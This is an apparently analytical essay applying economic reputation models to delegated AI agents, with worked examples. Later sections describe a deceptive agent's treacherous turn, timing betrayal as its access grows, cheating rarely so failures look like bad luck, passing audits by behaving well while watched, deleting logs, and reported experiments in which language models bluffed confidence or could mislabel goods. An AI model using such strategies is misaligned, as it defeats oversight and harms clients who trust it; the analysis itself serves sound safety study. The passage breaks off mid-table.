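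1. A client that withholds trust thinks the agent works carefully with probability at most 1/2. It therefore expects an acceptable result with probability at most 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75.
2. The true probability is 0.9. The client's error that night is therefore at least 0.9 ln(0.9/0.75) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.25) = 0.0725.
3. From the start, clients gave a probability of 5% to an agent that always works carefully. Whatever record this agent produces, their forecasts gave it at least one twentieth of its true probability. Their total error, over any number of nights, is therefore at most ln 20 = 3.00.
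4. The total error is the sum of the expected errors on each night. Each night of distrust uses up at least 0.0725, so the expected number of such nights is at most 3.00/0.0725, or about 41.

With the same numbers, an acceptable result on a night of distrust multiplies the probability that the agent is committed by at least 0.9/0.75 = 1.2, while an unacceptable one multiplies it by at most 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. If clients are only just unwilling to trust, nine acceptable results and one unacceptable one multiply it by 1.2⁹ × 0.4, or about 2. A probability that starts at 5% can double only a few times before clients have to trust the agent.

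The limit holds in every equilibrium and doesn't depend on δ. It is an average, so an unlucky agent can wait longer. In many equilibria, clients trust the agent sooner. The next table shows how the limit changes with noise and the clients' prior belief. Careful work succeeds 90% of the time in every row except the first.

| Monitoring | Prior 5% | Prior 1% | Prior 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 4 | 7 | 10 |
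| q = 0.6 | 41 | 64 | 95 |
| q = 0.8 | 275 | 423 | 634 |
| q = 0.89 | 22,000 | 34,000 | 51,000 |

The wait depends much less on the prior than on the noise. Making the committed type fifty times rarer slightly more than doubles the wait, while raising q from 0.6 to 0.8 makes it nearly seven times as long.

In the worst case for the agent, the nights of distrust all come at the beginning, and on each one it earns 0 for careful work instead of 2. With q = 0.6 and a 5% prior, its payoff is therefore at least 2 − 2 × 41.3 × (1 − δ). This lower bound is 1.17 at δ = 0.99 and 1.92 at δ = 0.999. At δ = 0.9 it is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

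The 1.92 is more than the 1.67 that a known opportunist can earn from one-time clients. The gap is larger when q = 0.8. Clients then never trust a known opportunist, so it earns 1, but an agent with δ = 0.999 and a 5% chance of being committed earns at least 1.45. Doubt about the agent's type can therefore support trust even when the threat of losing future work is not enough to do so.

The guarantee covers only the agent's payoff and doesn't ensure that the agent works carefully. Suppose clients also think there is some chance that the agent is committed to working carefully on just over half of all nights, chosen at random. They would trust such an agent, and its payoff would average almost 2.5. A very patient opportunist can imitate it and earn about as much, while its clients average about 1.5 instead of 3.

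The guarantee also requires that clients keep seeing informative results while they distrust the agent. This happens in the delegation game because an agent with limited access still does the accounts. But a client might not hire an agent it distrusts, and Mailath and Samuelson use a purchase game to show that the guarantee then disappears. If nobody buys, the seller can't produce results that would change buyers' minds, so distrust can last forever even when buyers think the seller might be committed to quality.

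Outside evidence about the agent's type weakens the guarantee but doesn't always eliminate it. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model by Hu in which clients see exactly what the agent did and also receive an independent hint about its type every round. Enough hints eventually reveal an opportunist, but imitating a committed agent can still help it, because clients who expect an opportunist to cut corners and see careful work instead have to reconsider whether the agent is committed. With hints that are right 60% of the time, a very patient opportunist still gets at least about 1.77. At 70% accuracy the guarantee is barely above 1, and above about 78% it disappears.

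### Why noise wears a reputation down

An opportunist can build a reputation under noisy monitoring but can't keep it forever. Cripps and colleagues proved that, in every equilibrium and for any fixed δ below 1, clients eventually become certain that they are dealing with an opportunist.

When monitoring is noisy, a single lapse does little damage to the agent's reputation. Suppose clients are 95% sure that the agent is committed, and think an opportunist would cut corners on one night in 20. An unacceptable result lowers their belief only to 94.3%, while an acceptable one raises it to 95.1%. Cutting corners tonight raises the probability of an unacceptable result by 0.3, so it gives the agent a sure gain of 1 but lowers its expected reputation by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

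Even so, the lapses gradually erode clients' trust. If the agent cuts corners on one night in 20, its success rate is 88.5% instead of 90%. It takes about 2,500 nights for that difference to lower clients' belief that the agent never cuts corners from 95% to 50%. After 10,000 nights, their belief will typically be well below 1%.

The agent might try to avoid this by never lapsing, but it can't do so in any equilibrium. The proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that clients never learn the truth about an opportunist.

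1. If clients never learn the truth, they must eventually expect both types to behave the same way. Otherwise the results would tell the types apart.
2. They then expect careful work every night, so they trust the agent whatever the latest results.
3. The agent eventually recognises that its results no longer affect its access.
4. An opportunist in that position cuts corners, because it gains 1 and loses nothing. The two types therefore behave differently after all.

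The proof assumes that monitoring is noisy. Under perfect monitoring, a single lapse would reveal the opportunist, and fear of that can keep it careful forever. The proof also assumes that results distinguish careful from careless work in the long run. Finally, it assumes that the committed type behaves in a way an opportunist would not choose in a single round, because a reputation for something the agent would do anyway can last.

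An agent's reputation eventually disappears even if the agent can't see how much its client trusts it. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) shows this for a client that stays for the whole game and keeps its beliefs private, so the agent can't see when a lapse would be nearly harmless. If the client's private record leads it to act for long enough as though it were convinced, the agent eventually works this out from what it does see. The paper also shows that the same limit on how long the learning takes applies to all equilibria.

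None of this happens to an agent that really is committed. On average, its clients' belief in it rises or stays the same. A long record can therefore separate committed agents from opportunists if the opportunists give in to small temptations. An opportunist that is waiting for one large opportunity has no reason to give in to small ones.

### After the reputation has gone

The two theorems are compatible because they concern different times. Fudenberg and Levine guarantee a patient opportunist a high expected payoff, calculated at the start of the game. For a given prior, this guarantee holds if δ is high enough. Cripps and colleagues fix both the prior and δ, and show that the opportunist eventually loses its reputation as the game goes on.

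At δ = 0.99 in the running example, the first 300 nights carry 95% of the weight in the agent's payoff. Clients who arrive later can fare badly without much affecting that payoff as valued at the start. The guarantee also depends on how likely clients currently think it is that the agent is committed. It is 1.17 when they put the chance at 5%, but less than 1 once they put it below 2.7%. The agent can get 1 anyway by always cutting corners. A run of lucky results can bring the belief back up, but this becomes less likely over time.

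Clients therefore have reason to care how long an agent has been working before they hire it. They may not know, since it may have started long before they met it. Mailath and Samuelson give this as one reason to study the long run, even though an agent at the start of the game places little value on it.

Cooperation can continue after an agent loses its reputation. Once clients are sure that the agent is an opportunist, play settles into some equilibrium of the game in which everyone knows this. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, clients in one such equilibrium limit access for eight nights after each bad result, which keeps an agent with δ = 0.9 careful whenever they trust it. In another, clients never trust the agent again, and the theorem does not determine which equilibrium follows.

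With q = 0.8 and one-time clients, permanent distrust is the only equilibrium, so cooperation stops once the reputation is lost. More noise therefore makes a reputation slower to build and allows less cooperation after it is gone.

### Shorter records and edited records

Clients can identify an opportunist because they have access to an unlimited record. Several economists have studied what happens when that record is limited.

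Mailath and Samuelson describe a rating system, designed by Ekmekci in 2011, in which an agency sees all the results but publishes only a rating, chosen from a short list. Clients see only the latest rating. They trust an agent with a high rating and punish one with a low rating for a while. The agent works carefully whenever it isn't being punished, punishments are rare, and a sufficiently patient agent's payoff stays close to 2 after any history. A committed agent and an opportunist in good standing have the same rating, so clients never learn the agent's type, and this keeps honesty profitable.

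Simply shortening the record can work much less well. In a model by Liu, each client sees only what the agent did in the previous round. In a simple version where clients think there is at least a 50% chance that the agent is committed to working carefully, an opportunist with a good record always cuts corners. With a bad record, it works carefully half the time until its record is good again. In the long run, it works carefully in a third of all rounds. When Liu and Skrzypacz let clients see a longer stretch of recent rounds, the opportunist similarly built up a clean record and cut corners as soon as it had one.

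Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, finds better results if clients see only how many times the agent cut corners in its last K rounds, not the order of its actions. A patient agent can then secure nearly the full reward for careful work even if K is 1, but clients do well in every equilibrium only if K is small. Suppose K is 10 and an opportunist cuts corners once every ten rounds. A client who sees one lapse in the last ten rounds knows that the agent isn't committed to careful work, but expects a lapse in the next round with a probability of only about one in ten. The client therefore keeps trusting the agent despite the lapse. With a shorter record, one lapse would be a reason for distrust. Pei assumes that an agent gains less from cheating when clients trust it than when they don't. In the running example the agent gains 1 either way, so the theorem doesn't cover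 that example.

Clients can also misread a full record. Jehiel and Samuelson model clients who assume that each type of agent is equally likely to work carefully in every round, so they consider only the totals of careful and careless rounds. A patient opportunist first builds up whatever record it needs. It then cuts corners as often as it can without losing the clients' trust, working carefully whenever its record is about to fall too low, and they never find out what it is doing. Ranking agents by overall success rate in a marketplace encourages users to judge them by totals in the same way.

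Records that agents can edit are worse than short ones. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei 2023), an opportunist can erase its action in a round, which reduces its payoff less than careful work would have. A committed agent never erases anything. Clients see what remains but not how much is missing, so the only sign of honesty is a long clean record, and they treat a short one with suspicion. As agents' expected lifespans grow, clients expect committed agents to have longer records, so a convincing record takes longer to build. For long-lived agents, the opportunist's payoff falls almost to what it would get under permanent distrust. This happens even if opportunists are rare, because clients suspect every agent with a short record.

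Pei cites evidence that 99.3% of reviews on eBay were positive even though many buyers were dissatisfied, which suggests that sellers get bad reviews removed. An AI agent would create the same problem if it could delete its own logs, persuade a marketplace to drop complaints, or easily start again under a new name.

### Replacing the agent

Most of these models tie the client to one agent, but a real client can usually dismiss it and hire another. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) studies this choice, mainly for voters and politicians but also for other jobs. Each period, a client who cares only about that period looks at the current agent's record and either keeps the agent or draws a new one from a pool. Some agents in the pool always work carefully, and the rest are opportunists who want to keep the job but dislike effort.

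If the incentives are strong enough, there is an equilibrium in which every agent always works carefully. But there are also equilibria in which opportunists keep returning to the job and shirking. In those, clients sometimes dismiss an agent whose record suggests it is better than average, because they expect an opportunist with that record to be more likely to shirk than a newly hired opportunist.

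If the incentives are too weak to keep opportunists careful in every period, the long-run outcome is better. In every equilibrium, clients eventually replace each opportunist they hire, and at some point they hire a committed agent and keep it forever. This happens because opportunists sometimes shirk, so their records come to distinguish them from committed agents. When committed agents are rare, clients expect little from a new hire and are slow to dismiss anyone, but an opportunist's record eventually becomes so bad that a new hire looks better.

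This gives a client with noisy results a way to get careful work when punishment can't deter cheating. But the client needs a pool that contains some committed agents, and it may have to go through many bad ones before it finds one. The agent it keeps must also stay the same.

### Agents that change

Cripps and colleagues concluded that a reputation can last only if something keeps renewing clients' uncertainty about the agent's type. This can happen, for example, if the type can change. A diner who has a bad meal at a favourite restaurant may suspect a new chef instead of deciding that all the earlier meals were flukes.

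Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations*, assume a small chance each round that a new agent, with a newly drawn type, secretly replaces the old one. Clients can then never be certain that they face an opportunist, because a committed agent might just have arrived. If the agent is replaced in one round in 1,000 and 5% of replacements are committed, the probability that the agent is committed never falls below 1 in 20,000. That is enough for a patient agent to rebuild its reputation, however bad its record.

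With the running example's numbers and δ = 0.999, their formula guarantees the agent at least 1.70 a night after any history. If replacements come once in a million nights, the guarantee is still 1.54. But an agent that expects someone to replace it within about 100 nights, and that cares only about its own jobs, has a δ of at most 0.99, and the formula then guarantees it nothing.

When an agent's type can change, its reputation can also move in cycles. In a model by Phelan with perfect monitoring, clients' belief in the agent roughly doubles with each careful round, until an opportunist exploits its reputation and has to start again. While the agent is rebuilding clients' trust, the chance of a lapse is the same in every round.

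The fear that an agent might get worse can be useful too. Mailath and Samuelson studied a competent firm that wants to show customers it isn't incompetent. If its type never changes, customers eventually become so sure of its competence that one more result can't affect their opinion. The firm then has no reason to make an effort, and because customers foresee this, the incentive disappears from the start. If an incompetent firm might replace it at any time, customers can't become certain, so each good result still matters. As long as effort costs little enough, there is an equilibrium in which a competent firm always makes it.

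### Model updates

These theories describe something like what happens when a developer updates the model behind an AI agent while the agent keeps its name and record. Treating an update as a change of type is an inference, since none of the economists had software in mind. But Mailath and Samuelson say a replacement need not be literal, and could instead be the loss of a key employee or a change in technology.

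Clients often can't tell when an update happens. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model providers disclose. All nine give their models dated or numbered identifiers, and five explain how to keep using one fixed version. Only two publish a central list showing which version a general name currently refers to. None publishes enough for an outsider to check that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. DeepSeek, for example, has used the name deepseek-chat for several successive versions since May 2024. Providers can also change instructions, safety filters or the routing of requests while the model itself stays the same.

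Even a dated version of a model may change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a test that was run twice on the same dated version of GPT-4o, which was acting as an evaluator of other agents. The test showed a clear effect in all eight runs in May 2026 and no effect in any run in June. The researchers infer that OpenAI had changed the model without announcing it, but they did not observe the change directly, and this is a single case with an old model.

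If updates happen at random once every 100 nights on average, a record that ended 69 nights ago has a 50% chance of describing an earlier version. Even a flawless record of a thousand nights is then weak evidence of what the agent will do tonight, unless the new version resembles the old one. It often will, because developers usually build new versions from old ones. The theory instead assumes that each new type is drawn independently. It also assumes that agents change one at a time, but an update can change every agent built on the same model on the same night, so hiring several of them doesn't protect a client.

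Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, proposes that a change of model should cancel the evidence collected before it and trigger new tests. Claims about an agent would also expire after a set time, such as thirty days. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) similarly suggests that clients block an update until it passes their own tests. Both proposals work best when clients learn about updates. Otherwise, clients have to guess how quickly old evidence goes out of date, and an expiry date is a crude estimate.

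Cancelling the record can also hurt careful agents. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, an always-careful agent that clients give a 5% chance of being committed may face up to 41 nights of distrust on average before it has established itself. If updates come every 50 nights and each one resets its record, it could spend most of its working life earning trust that it soon loses, and an opportunist would have little reason to try to earn that trust at all.

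## Can a deceptive agent build a reputation and then exploit it?

The opportunists described so far eventually lose their reputations because they give in to small temptations. A deceptive agent can ignore those and wait for a large one. Until then it works as carefully as a committed agent, so their records look the same.

Economists studied this strategy long before it became a concern in AI. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) considers someone who must decide whether to trust another person without knowing their motives. That person may be a friend, who wants the same outcome, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Either can promise anything, so they earn trust only through conduct, by repeatedly giving accurate information or doing useful work. An enemy can earn trust this way and then exploit it. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study secret intelligence sources, note that enemies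 in such models typically spend a period building trust before they exploit it.

### When an enemy tells the truth

A simplified two-round version shows the trade-off an enemy faces. In each round, an adviser tells a client whether a payment request is genuine. If the client follows true advice, it gains that round's stake and an enemy adviser loses the same amount. If the advice is false, the client loses the stake and the enemy gains it. Advice the client ignores has no effect. The client starts more than 50% sure that the adviser is a friend, so it follows the first advice. After each round, it learns whether the advice was true.

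1. In the last round an enemy has no reputation to protect, so it lies and gains the stake.
2. Suppose the first stake is 1 and the second is S. If the enemy lies in the first round, it gains 1, but the client then ignores it.
3. If it tells the truth in the first round, it loses 1, keeps the client's trust, and gains S by lying in the second.
4. The truth is therefore the better choice if S − 1 > 1, or S > 2.

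If the stakes are the same in every round, the enemy lies in the first round, however many rounds there are. Each true answer helps the client at the enemy's expense, and the enemy can recover that loss only if a later lie is worth much more. If the stakes over four rounds are 1, 3, 9 and 9, the enemy tells the truth twice and lies in the third round.

Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, let the players choose how the stakes change over time. An adviser reports what it knows to a decision-maker, who is the potential deceiver and may hide a bias toward a different decision. If the possible bias is large, the best equilibrium for both players starts with small stakes and raises them, because a biased decision-maker behaves well early on only if much more is at stake later.

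In one example with ten rounds, the adviser thinks there is a 90% chance that the decision-maker is biased, and the stakes quadruple every round, so the last round carries 75% of the total. A biased decision-maker imitates an unbiased one perfectly for the first six rounds, so the adviser learns nothing from those rounds. Two-thirds of biased decision-makers then reveal their bias in rounds 7 and 8, which together carry only 6% of the stakes. One in nine waits until the last round to betray the adviser.

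In these models, a single betrayal exposes the deceiver. Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* (1992) extended Sobel's model to financial insiders and gurus whose private information is sometimes wrong. Because the public can't tell a lie from an honest mistake, a dishonest adviser can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever becoming certain that the adviser is dishonest.

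Suppose an honest adviser's forecasts are right 80% of the time. A deceptive adviser who has the same information but lies half the time is right 50% of the time. A client who is 80% sure the adviser is honest becomes 62% sure after one wrong forecast, but two correct ones bring the client back to 80%. If the adviser is deceptive, the client's trust still declines over the years, as trust in any opportunist does under noisy monitoring, but the adviser can profit from many lies in the meantime.

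### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the AI version of this strategy in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it the treacherous turn. While an AI with goals its developers would reject is weak, it has a reason to cooperate, because they would shut it down or change it if it misbehaved. Once it is too strong for them to stop, that reason disappears and it pursues its own goals. Bostrom used this to criticise testing an AI in a confined environment and releasing it if it behaves well, because a friendly AI and an unfriendly one would both behave well in the test.

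The delegation game shows how large a temptation has to be to make betrayal worthwhile. Let G be the one-off gain from betrayal, on top of the 2 the agent would have earned that night anyway. Let v be the value of trust, the extra amount the agent earns per round when the client trusts it. Here v is 2 − 1 = 1.

1. If the agent betrays the client tonight, it gains G once.
2. The client notices and permanently limits its access, which costs the agent v in every later round.
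3. In tonight's terms, those losses add up to v(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which equals v × δ/(1 − δ).
4. Betrayal therefore pays if G > δ/(1 − δ) × v.

The threshold is 9 at δ = 0.9, 99 at δ = 0.99 and 999 at δ = 0.999. Ordinary corner-cutting gains the agent only 1, which exceeds the threshold only if δ is below 1/2, as in the grim-trigger calculation. A patient agent therefore resists small temptations, but for any δ below 1, a large enough gain would make it betray the client.

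Noise lowers the threshold in two ways. First, clients sometimes punish the agent for bad luck, which makes their trust worth less to it. In the running example, a known opportunist with one-time clients can earn at most 1.67, so v is 0.67 and the threshold at δ = 0.99 falls to 66. Second, the client may not trace a betrayal to the agent. If it does so only 30% of the time, a threshold of 99 falls to about 30.

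### Why wait?

If nothing in this comparison changes over time, an agent that ever has a reason to betray its client has it on the first night and acts on it then. A deceptive agent therefore waits only if it expects a better opportunity later.

A deceptive agent has a reason to delay betrayal if its access is growing. Suppose v is 1 and betrayal would gain the agent 200 tonight, which is far above the threshold at δ = 0.99. Betraying now is worth 201, including tonight's ordinary benefit from trust, while waiting one night is worth 1 + 0.99 × 201 = 199.99. But if the client extends the agent's access so that both the gain and the value of trust grow by 1% a night, waiting is worth 1 + 0.99 × 1.01 × 201 = 201.98. The agent then behaves well as long as its access keeps growing at that rate, and betrays the client when the growth stops. A client that rewards good behaviour with more access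 could easily mistake this for reliability.

Growing capability has the same effect. Suppose an attempted betrayal succeeds with probability s. If it succeeds, the client can no longer limit the agent's access, so the agent gains G and loses nothing. If it fails, the agent gains nothing and loses the client's trust, which is worth 99. The agent will therefore attempt it if sG > (1 − s) × 99. With a 10% chance of success, G has to be above 891, but with a 90% chance it only has to be above 11. Bostrom had this situation in mind, since a more capable AI is more likely to succeed and has less to fear from punishment.

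If the agent knows the end date, the restraint weakens as that date approaches and disappears in the last round. At δ = 0.99, the threshold is 39 instead of 99 when 50 rounds remain after the current one, and 9.5 when ten remain. In the last round it is zero, so any gain is enough to make betrayal worthwhile. These figures assume that the agent must take the opportunity now or lose it. If the opportunity stays open and is worth less than 99, the agent does best to work carefully until the last round and then betray the client.

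If clients also know when the agent will stop working with them, they can expect it to exploit its reputation near that date and withdraw their trust beforehand. They can't do so if only the agent knows the date, for example because it has read a message about its planned replacement.

The threshold also depends on the agent caring about ordinary rounds. An agent that wants only one large success, such as copying a particular file, gets nothing from being paid to do invoices, so v is zero and the loss of future work doesn't restrain it. It behaves well only because a premature attempt might fail and leave it no chance to try again.

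Whether a deceptive agent acts now or waits depends on how quickly its chances improve and how patient it is. Suppose an attempt has a 20% chance of success today and a 50% chance after a hundred more rounds. With a discount factor of δ = 0.99 per round, the later attempt is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 0.5 = 0.18 of a success today, which is less than 0.20, so the agent acts now. At δ = 0.999 the later attempt is worth 0.45, so the agent waits. Although patience makes an ordinary opportunist more honest, a patient deceptive agent is more dangerous because it spends longer building trust and is more likely to succeed when it acts.

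### What a good record rules out

A long record can still tell the client a great deal. Suppose honest agents fail 10% of their tasks and sloppy agents fail 20%. After 100 tasks an honest agent will typically have failed ten. The probability of that record from an honest agent, divided by its probability from a sloppy one, is

(0.9/0.8)⁹⁰ × (0.1/0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 39.

An honest agent is therefore 39 times as likely as a sloppy one to produce this record. A client who at first thought the two were equally likely is now more than 97% sure that the agent isn't sloppy.

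If a deceptive agent imitates an honest one and also fails 10% of its tasks, every record is equally probable from either agent, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A client who initially assigns a 5% probability to deception will still assign it 5% after any number of tasks.

A good record can make deception seem more likely. Suppose the client initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is honest, a 45% chance that it is sloppy and a 5% chance that it is a deceiver. After 100 tasks with ten failures, the chance that it is sloppy falls to 2%, while the chance that it is honest rises to 89% and the chance that it is a deceiver rises to 9%. The client is right to expect good work tomorrow, but deception now accounts for more than four-fifths of the remaining doubt, up from a tenth.

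### Hiding among ordinary failures

A deceiver can cheat rarely and let the client blame bad luck, rather than wait for one large opportunity. In the running example, cutting corners raises the chance of an unacceptable result from 10% to 40%. If the agent cuts corners on 2% of its tasks, its overall failure rate is 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 40% = 10.6%.

The next table shows how many tasks it typically takes before the agent's record is 20 times as likely if it is cheating as if it is honest. Evidence that strong would raise a 5% suspicion of cheating to about 50%.

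| Share of tasks on which the agent cuts corners | Failure rate | Tasks needed | Times it has cut corners by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 16% | 170 | 35 |
| 5% | 11.5% | 2,500 | 125 |
| 2% | 10.6% | 15,000 | 300 |
| 1% | 10.3% | 60,000 | 600 |

At one task a night, 15,000 tasks take 41 years. When cheating is already rare, halving its frequency means the client takes about four times as long to detect it from the record, so the agent can cheat twice as many times before it is caught.

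These figures also depend on the client knowing that the honest failure rate is exactly 10%. If the invoices might have become slightly harder, an increase of 0.6 percentage points doesn't prove deception, however many tasks the client counts. The client would have to find out why individual tasks failed.

Rare cheating gains an agent much only if some tasks are worth far more than others. If each instance gains the agent 1, cheating on 2% of tasks brings it an average of only 0.02 a night. But one payment in fifty might be worth 50 to the agent. If it can choose to cheat only on those, it gains as much on average as it would by cheating every night for a gain of 1.

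### Betrayal without honest agents to imitate

The deceivers discussed so far imitate agents that are honest whatever the payoffs, but clients may doubt that such agents exist. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2019) studies a game without them, in which every agent gains by working carelessly once a client trusts it. Agents differ only in how much effort careful work takes them, and clients don't know this. Each client sees the agent's whole record and hires it only once.

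A trusted agent gets a payoff of 1 if it cuts corners, and 1 minus its effort if it works carefully. An agent that isn't trusted gets 0. Suppose clients lose as much from cut corners as they gain from careful work, so they trust an agent if it works carefully at least half the time. If clients knew that careful work took an effort of 0.6, the agent could get at most 0.4, however patient it was. If the effort is still 0.6 but clients think it might be only 0.2, Pei's formula gives a maximum of 0.62.

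A high-cost agent gains by occasionally betraying clients without losing too much of its reputation. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, careful work makes clients more confident that the agent's cost is low, and each lapse makes them less confident. Once they are nearly certain, a high-cost agent cuts corners for a round, then rebuilds its reputation and does it again. In the long run, it works carefully at most about half the time. Low-cost agents also cut corners sometimes, so a lapse doesn't prove that an agent's cost is high.

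These are the best equilibria for the agent, and Pei doesn't show that play must settle into one of them. But they show that clients can't rule out exploitation by watching for the first lapse, because a lapse is weak evidence of a bad agent if even the best agents available lapse occasionally.

### Promises and stated confidence

Agents also make promises that clients can check. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, compare an honest agent, which chooses what to promise but always keeps its word, with an opportunist that can break its promises. They find that suspicion can prevent even the honest agent from benefiting from its honesty. In one equilibrium, clients believe that only an opportunist would promise high effort. The honest agent therefore promises low effort and delivers it, clients never trust any agent, and the honest agent gains nothing from its perfect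 record of keeping promises.

This equilibrium disappears if each kind of work is occasionally the only kind the agent can do. An honest agent then sometimes has to promise high effort, so clients can't treat that promise as a sign of deception. A patient agent that keeps its word is then sure to earn a good payoff.

An agent's confidence in its own work is harder to check than a promise, because even an agent that is 90% sure will sometimes fail. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that knows its chance of success on each task and reports either high or low confidence. The user then delegates the task for a fee or does it themselves. The agent may be honest or strategic, and may be more or less able. A strategic agent wants only the fees, which it receives even if it fails.

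Honest reporting by every agent provably can't be an equilibrium. Suppose the user believes all reports. A failure after a confident report then looks like an honest mistake, so an agent can claim high confidence on a task it expects to fail and collect the fee without being suspected of lying. Every strategic agent would do this, so the user would be wrong to believe all reports.

The bluff works because some agents are honest. Suppose delegating benefits the user only if the chance of success is above 80%. Seven tasks in ten are easy and succeed 95% of the time, while the rest are hard and succeed 40% of the time. If all agents are strategic and always report high confidence, a task with a confident report succeeds 78.5% of the time, so the user never delegates. If half of agents report honestly, tasks with confident reports succeed 85% of the time. The user then delegates whenever an agent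 reports high confidence, and strategic agents get paid for hard tasks that they will probably fail.

The user in this model sees a result only after delegating a task. A strategic agent can therefore protect its record by reporting low confidence on a task it expects to fail, so that the user doesn't delegate it. Arghal and colleagues show that an agent has a reason to under-report its confidence only if the user already thinks that most agents are dishonest. In that case, a clean record may partly reflect which tasks the agent avoided.

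Arghal and colleagues also put a language model in the agent's position and gave it the true probability of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. It also exaggerated on real tasks, where it had to estimate its own accuracy. But it bluffed less than the theory predicts when bluffing every time was the best strategy, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate and how safe its reputation was.

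By the paper's calculation, this behaviour would make users lose 68% of what they could gain from delegating. A user who understood the agent's incentives could recover less than a third of that loss. The rest cannot be recovered because the reports no longer contain the information the user needs.

### Evidence from outside the record

If a deceiver's work looks honest, the client needs other evidence about the deceiver. Dilmé and Kolb (2026), in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, study how such evidence affects the motive to build a reputation. They return to the chain store that fights price wars to convince competitors that it likes fighting. At the end of every period, everyone now also sees a noisy signal that depends on the store's true type but not on its actions.

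Let v be what the store gains in each period without a competitor, and x what a price war costs it. If x is at least δ/(1 − δ) × v, the store can never gain by fighting. This is the same comparison as in the betrayal condition, between one large cost or gain today and the value of a good reputation in every later period. If x is smaller and there are no outside signals, the store can keep early competitors out in a long enough game, however low its initial reputation.

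Signals lower the highest cost at which this still works, and that cost stays limited however patient the store is. A price war improves the store's reputation, but the signals gradually undo the improvement, so each war secures only a limited number of quiet periods. As δ approaches 1, the highest cost approaches v times that number. The number is larger if competitors are easy to deter, and generally smaller if each signal is more informative.

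Dilmé and Kolb give an example in which one signal alone would identify the store's type about 63% of the time. A price war raises the store's reputation to twice the level below which competitors enter. The paper's formula implies that even signals this weak bring the reputation back down to that level so quickly that a war is followed by fewer than five quiet periods on average. So if a war costs five times v, even an extremely patient store can't keep competitors out if its reputation starts low enough. Without signals, a store with δ = 0.99 could keep them out even if a war cost up to 99 times v.

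An audit of an AI agent could play the same role as these signals. Suppose honest agents pass an audit 90% of the time and deceivers pass 50% of the time. If an agent is a deceiver, about six independent audits would typically raise the estimated probability of that from 5% to 50%. No number of well-reconciled invoices could do the same. If deceivers pass 80% of the time, it takes about 66 audits. A deceiver that expects such audits has less to gain from months of good behaviour, because it may lose its reputation before it can exploit it.

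But the signals in the model depend only on the store's type. If an agent can pass an audit by behaving well during it, a deceiver will treat it like any other task and pass as often as an honest agent, so the likelihood ratio will stay at 1. An audit therefore has to reveal something the agent doesn't control, such as how it was trained or what its internal workings show about its goals. The model also assumes that each signal adds independent information, but repeating the same audit on the same agent may repeat the same mistake.

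Audits help a client avoid deceivers, but they can also lead opportunists to do worse work before they are exposed. An opportunist that works carefully only to seem committed has less reason to do so if outside evidence will soon expose it anyway, though the threat of losing access may still keep it careful.

### What imitation costs the deceiver

The main argument against worrying too much about this strategy is that a deceiver has to do good work for a long time first. In the delegation game, a client gets 3 a night if it trusts a careful agent and 1 a night if it never trusts the agent. After 1,000 nights of trust, the client is 2,000 ahead. If the agent then betrays it and the client loses 1,500, it is still 500 better off than if it had never trusted the agent.

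Waiting is also risky for the deceiver. If there is a 1% chance each night that the client switches to another agent, only 37% of deceivers will still have the client after 100 nights. Impatient deceivers, and those that misjudge their chances, will act too early, while they have access to little. Deceivers that wait for the best opportunity may be a small minority, as they are in the example from Atakan and colleagues.

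This is less reassuring when the final loss is large. The betrayal condition includes only the agent's gain, and the client may lose many times more. An agent with δ = 0.99 might sell a company's bank details for 150, which is above its threshold, and cost the company 50,000. A thousand nights of accurate bookkeeping would not make up for that, and no amount of past work can offset a loss from which the client can't recover.

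The argument also rests on the assumption that deceivers sacrifice something by imitating honest agents. Good conduct separates the two only if deceivers sacrifice more for it, so that at least some of them stop. An employee who cuts corners saves effort and can go home early. It is less clear what an AI agent would gain by doing the same. If a deceptive agent can work carefully without sacrificing anything it cares about, it can keep up the imitation for as long as it likes.

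A deceptive agent that never finds a betrayal worth committing will do the same work as an honest one. If the agent values its ordinary work, the client can get this result by limiting how much the agent could gain from a single betrayal, even without learning whether the agent is honest. But if the agent wants only one large success, no such limit will make it prefer honesty, so the client has to make that success impossible.

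## Do present AI agents exploit their reputations?

Researchers can easily model a deceptive agent that works honestly for months before betraying its client. Finding out whether present AI agents behave this way is much harder, because most experiments last only ten or twenty rounds. These experiments do show how agents treat their reputations when cheating is profitable, and whether other agents notice.

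### Sellers in a simulated market

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online market, TruthMarketTwin, in which ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on the old model GPT-4o, trade for ten rounds. Each seller decides what quality to produce and what quality to advertise, and the buyer discovers the true quality only after paying. The market sets the price according to the advertised quality, so sellers can lie about quality but can't undercut each other.

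| What the seller does | Seller's profit per unit | Buyer's gain per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality honestly | 4 | 4 |
| Sells low quality honestly | 1 | 1 |
| Sells low quality as high quality | 6 | −4 |

Buyers rated each purchase with a thumbs up or down, and the ratings became public after a delay. A seller could use a round to re-enter the market under a new identity, which cleared its bad ratings. Every seller was instructed that its sole objective was to maximise its profit over the ten rounds.

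In every round, the researchers also asked each seller what it would do in five situations. The sellers kept no memory of these questions, so answering them couldn't affect later play.

| What the question told the seller | Sellers choosing to exploit it |
|---|---|
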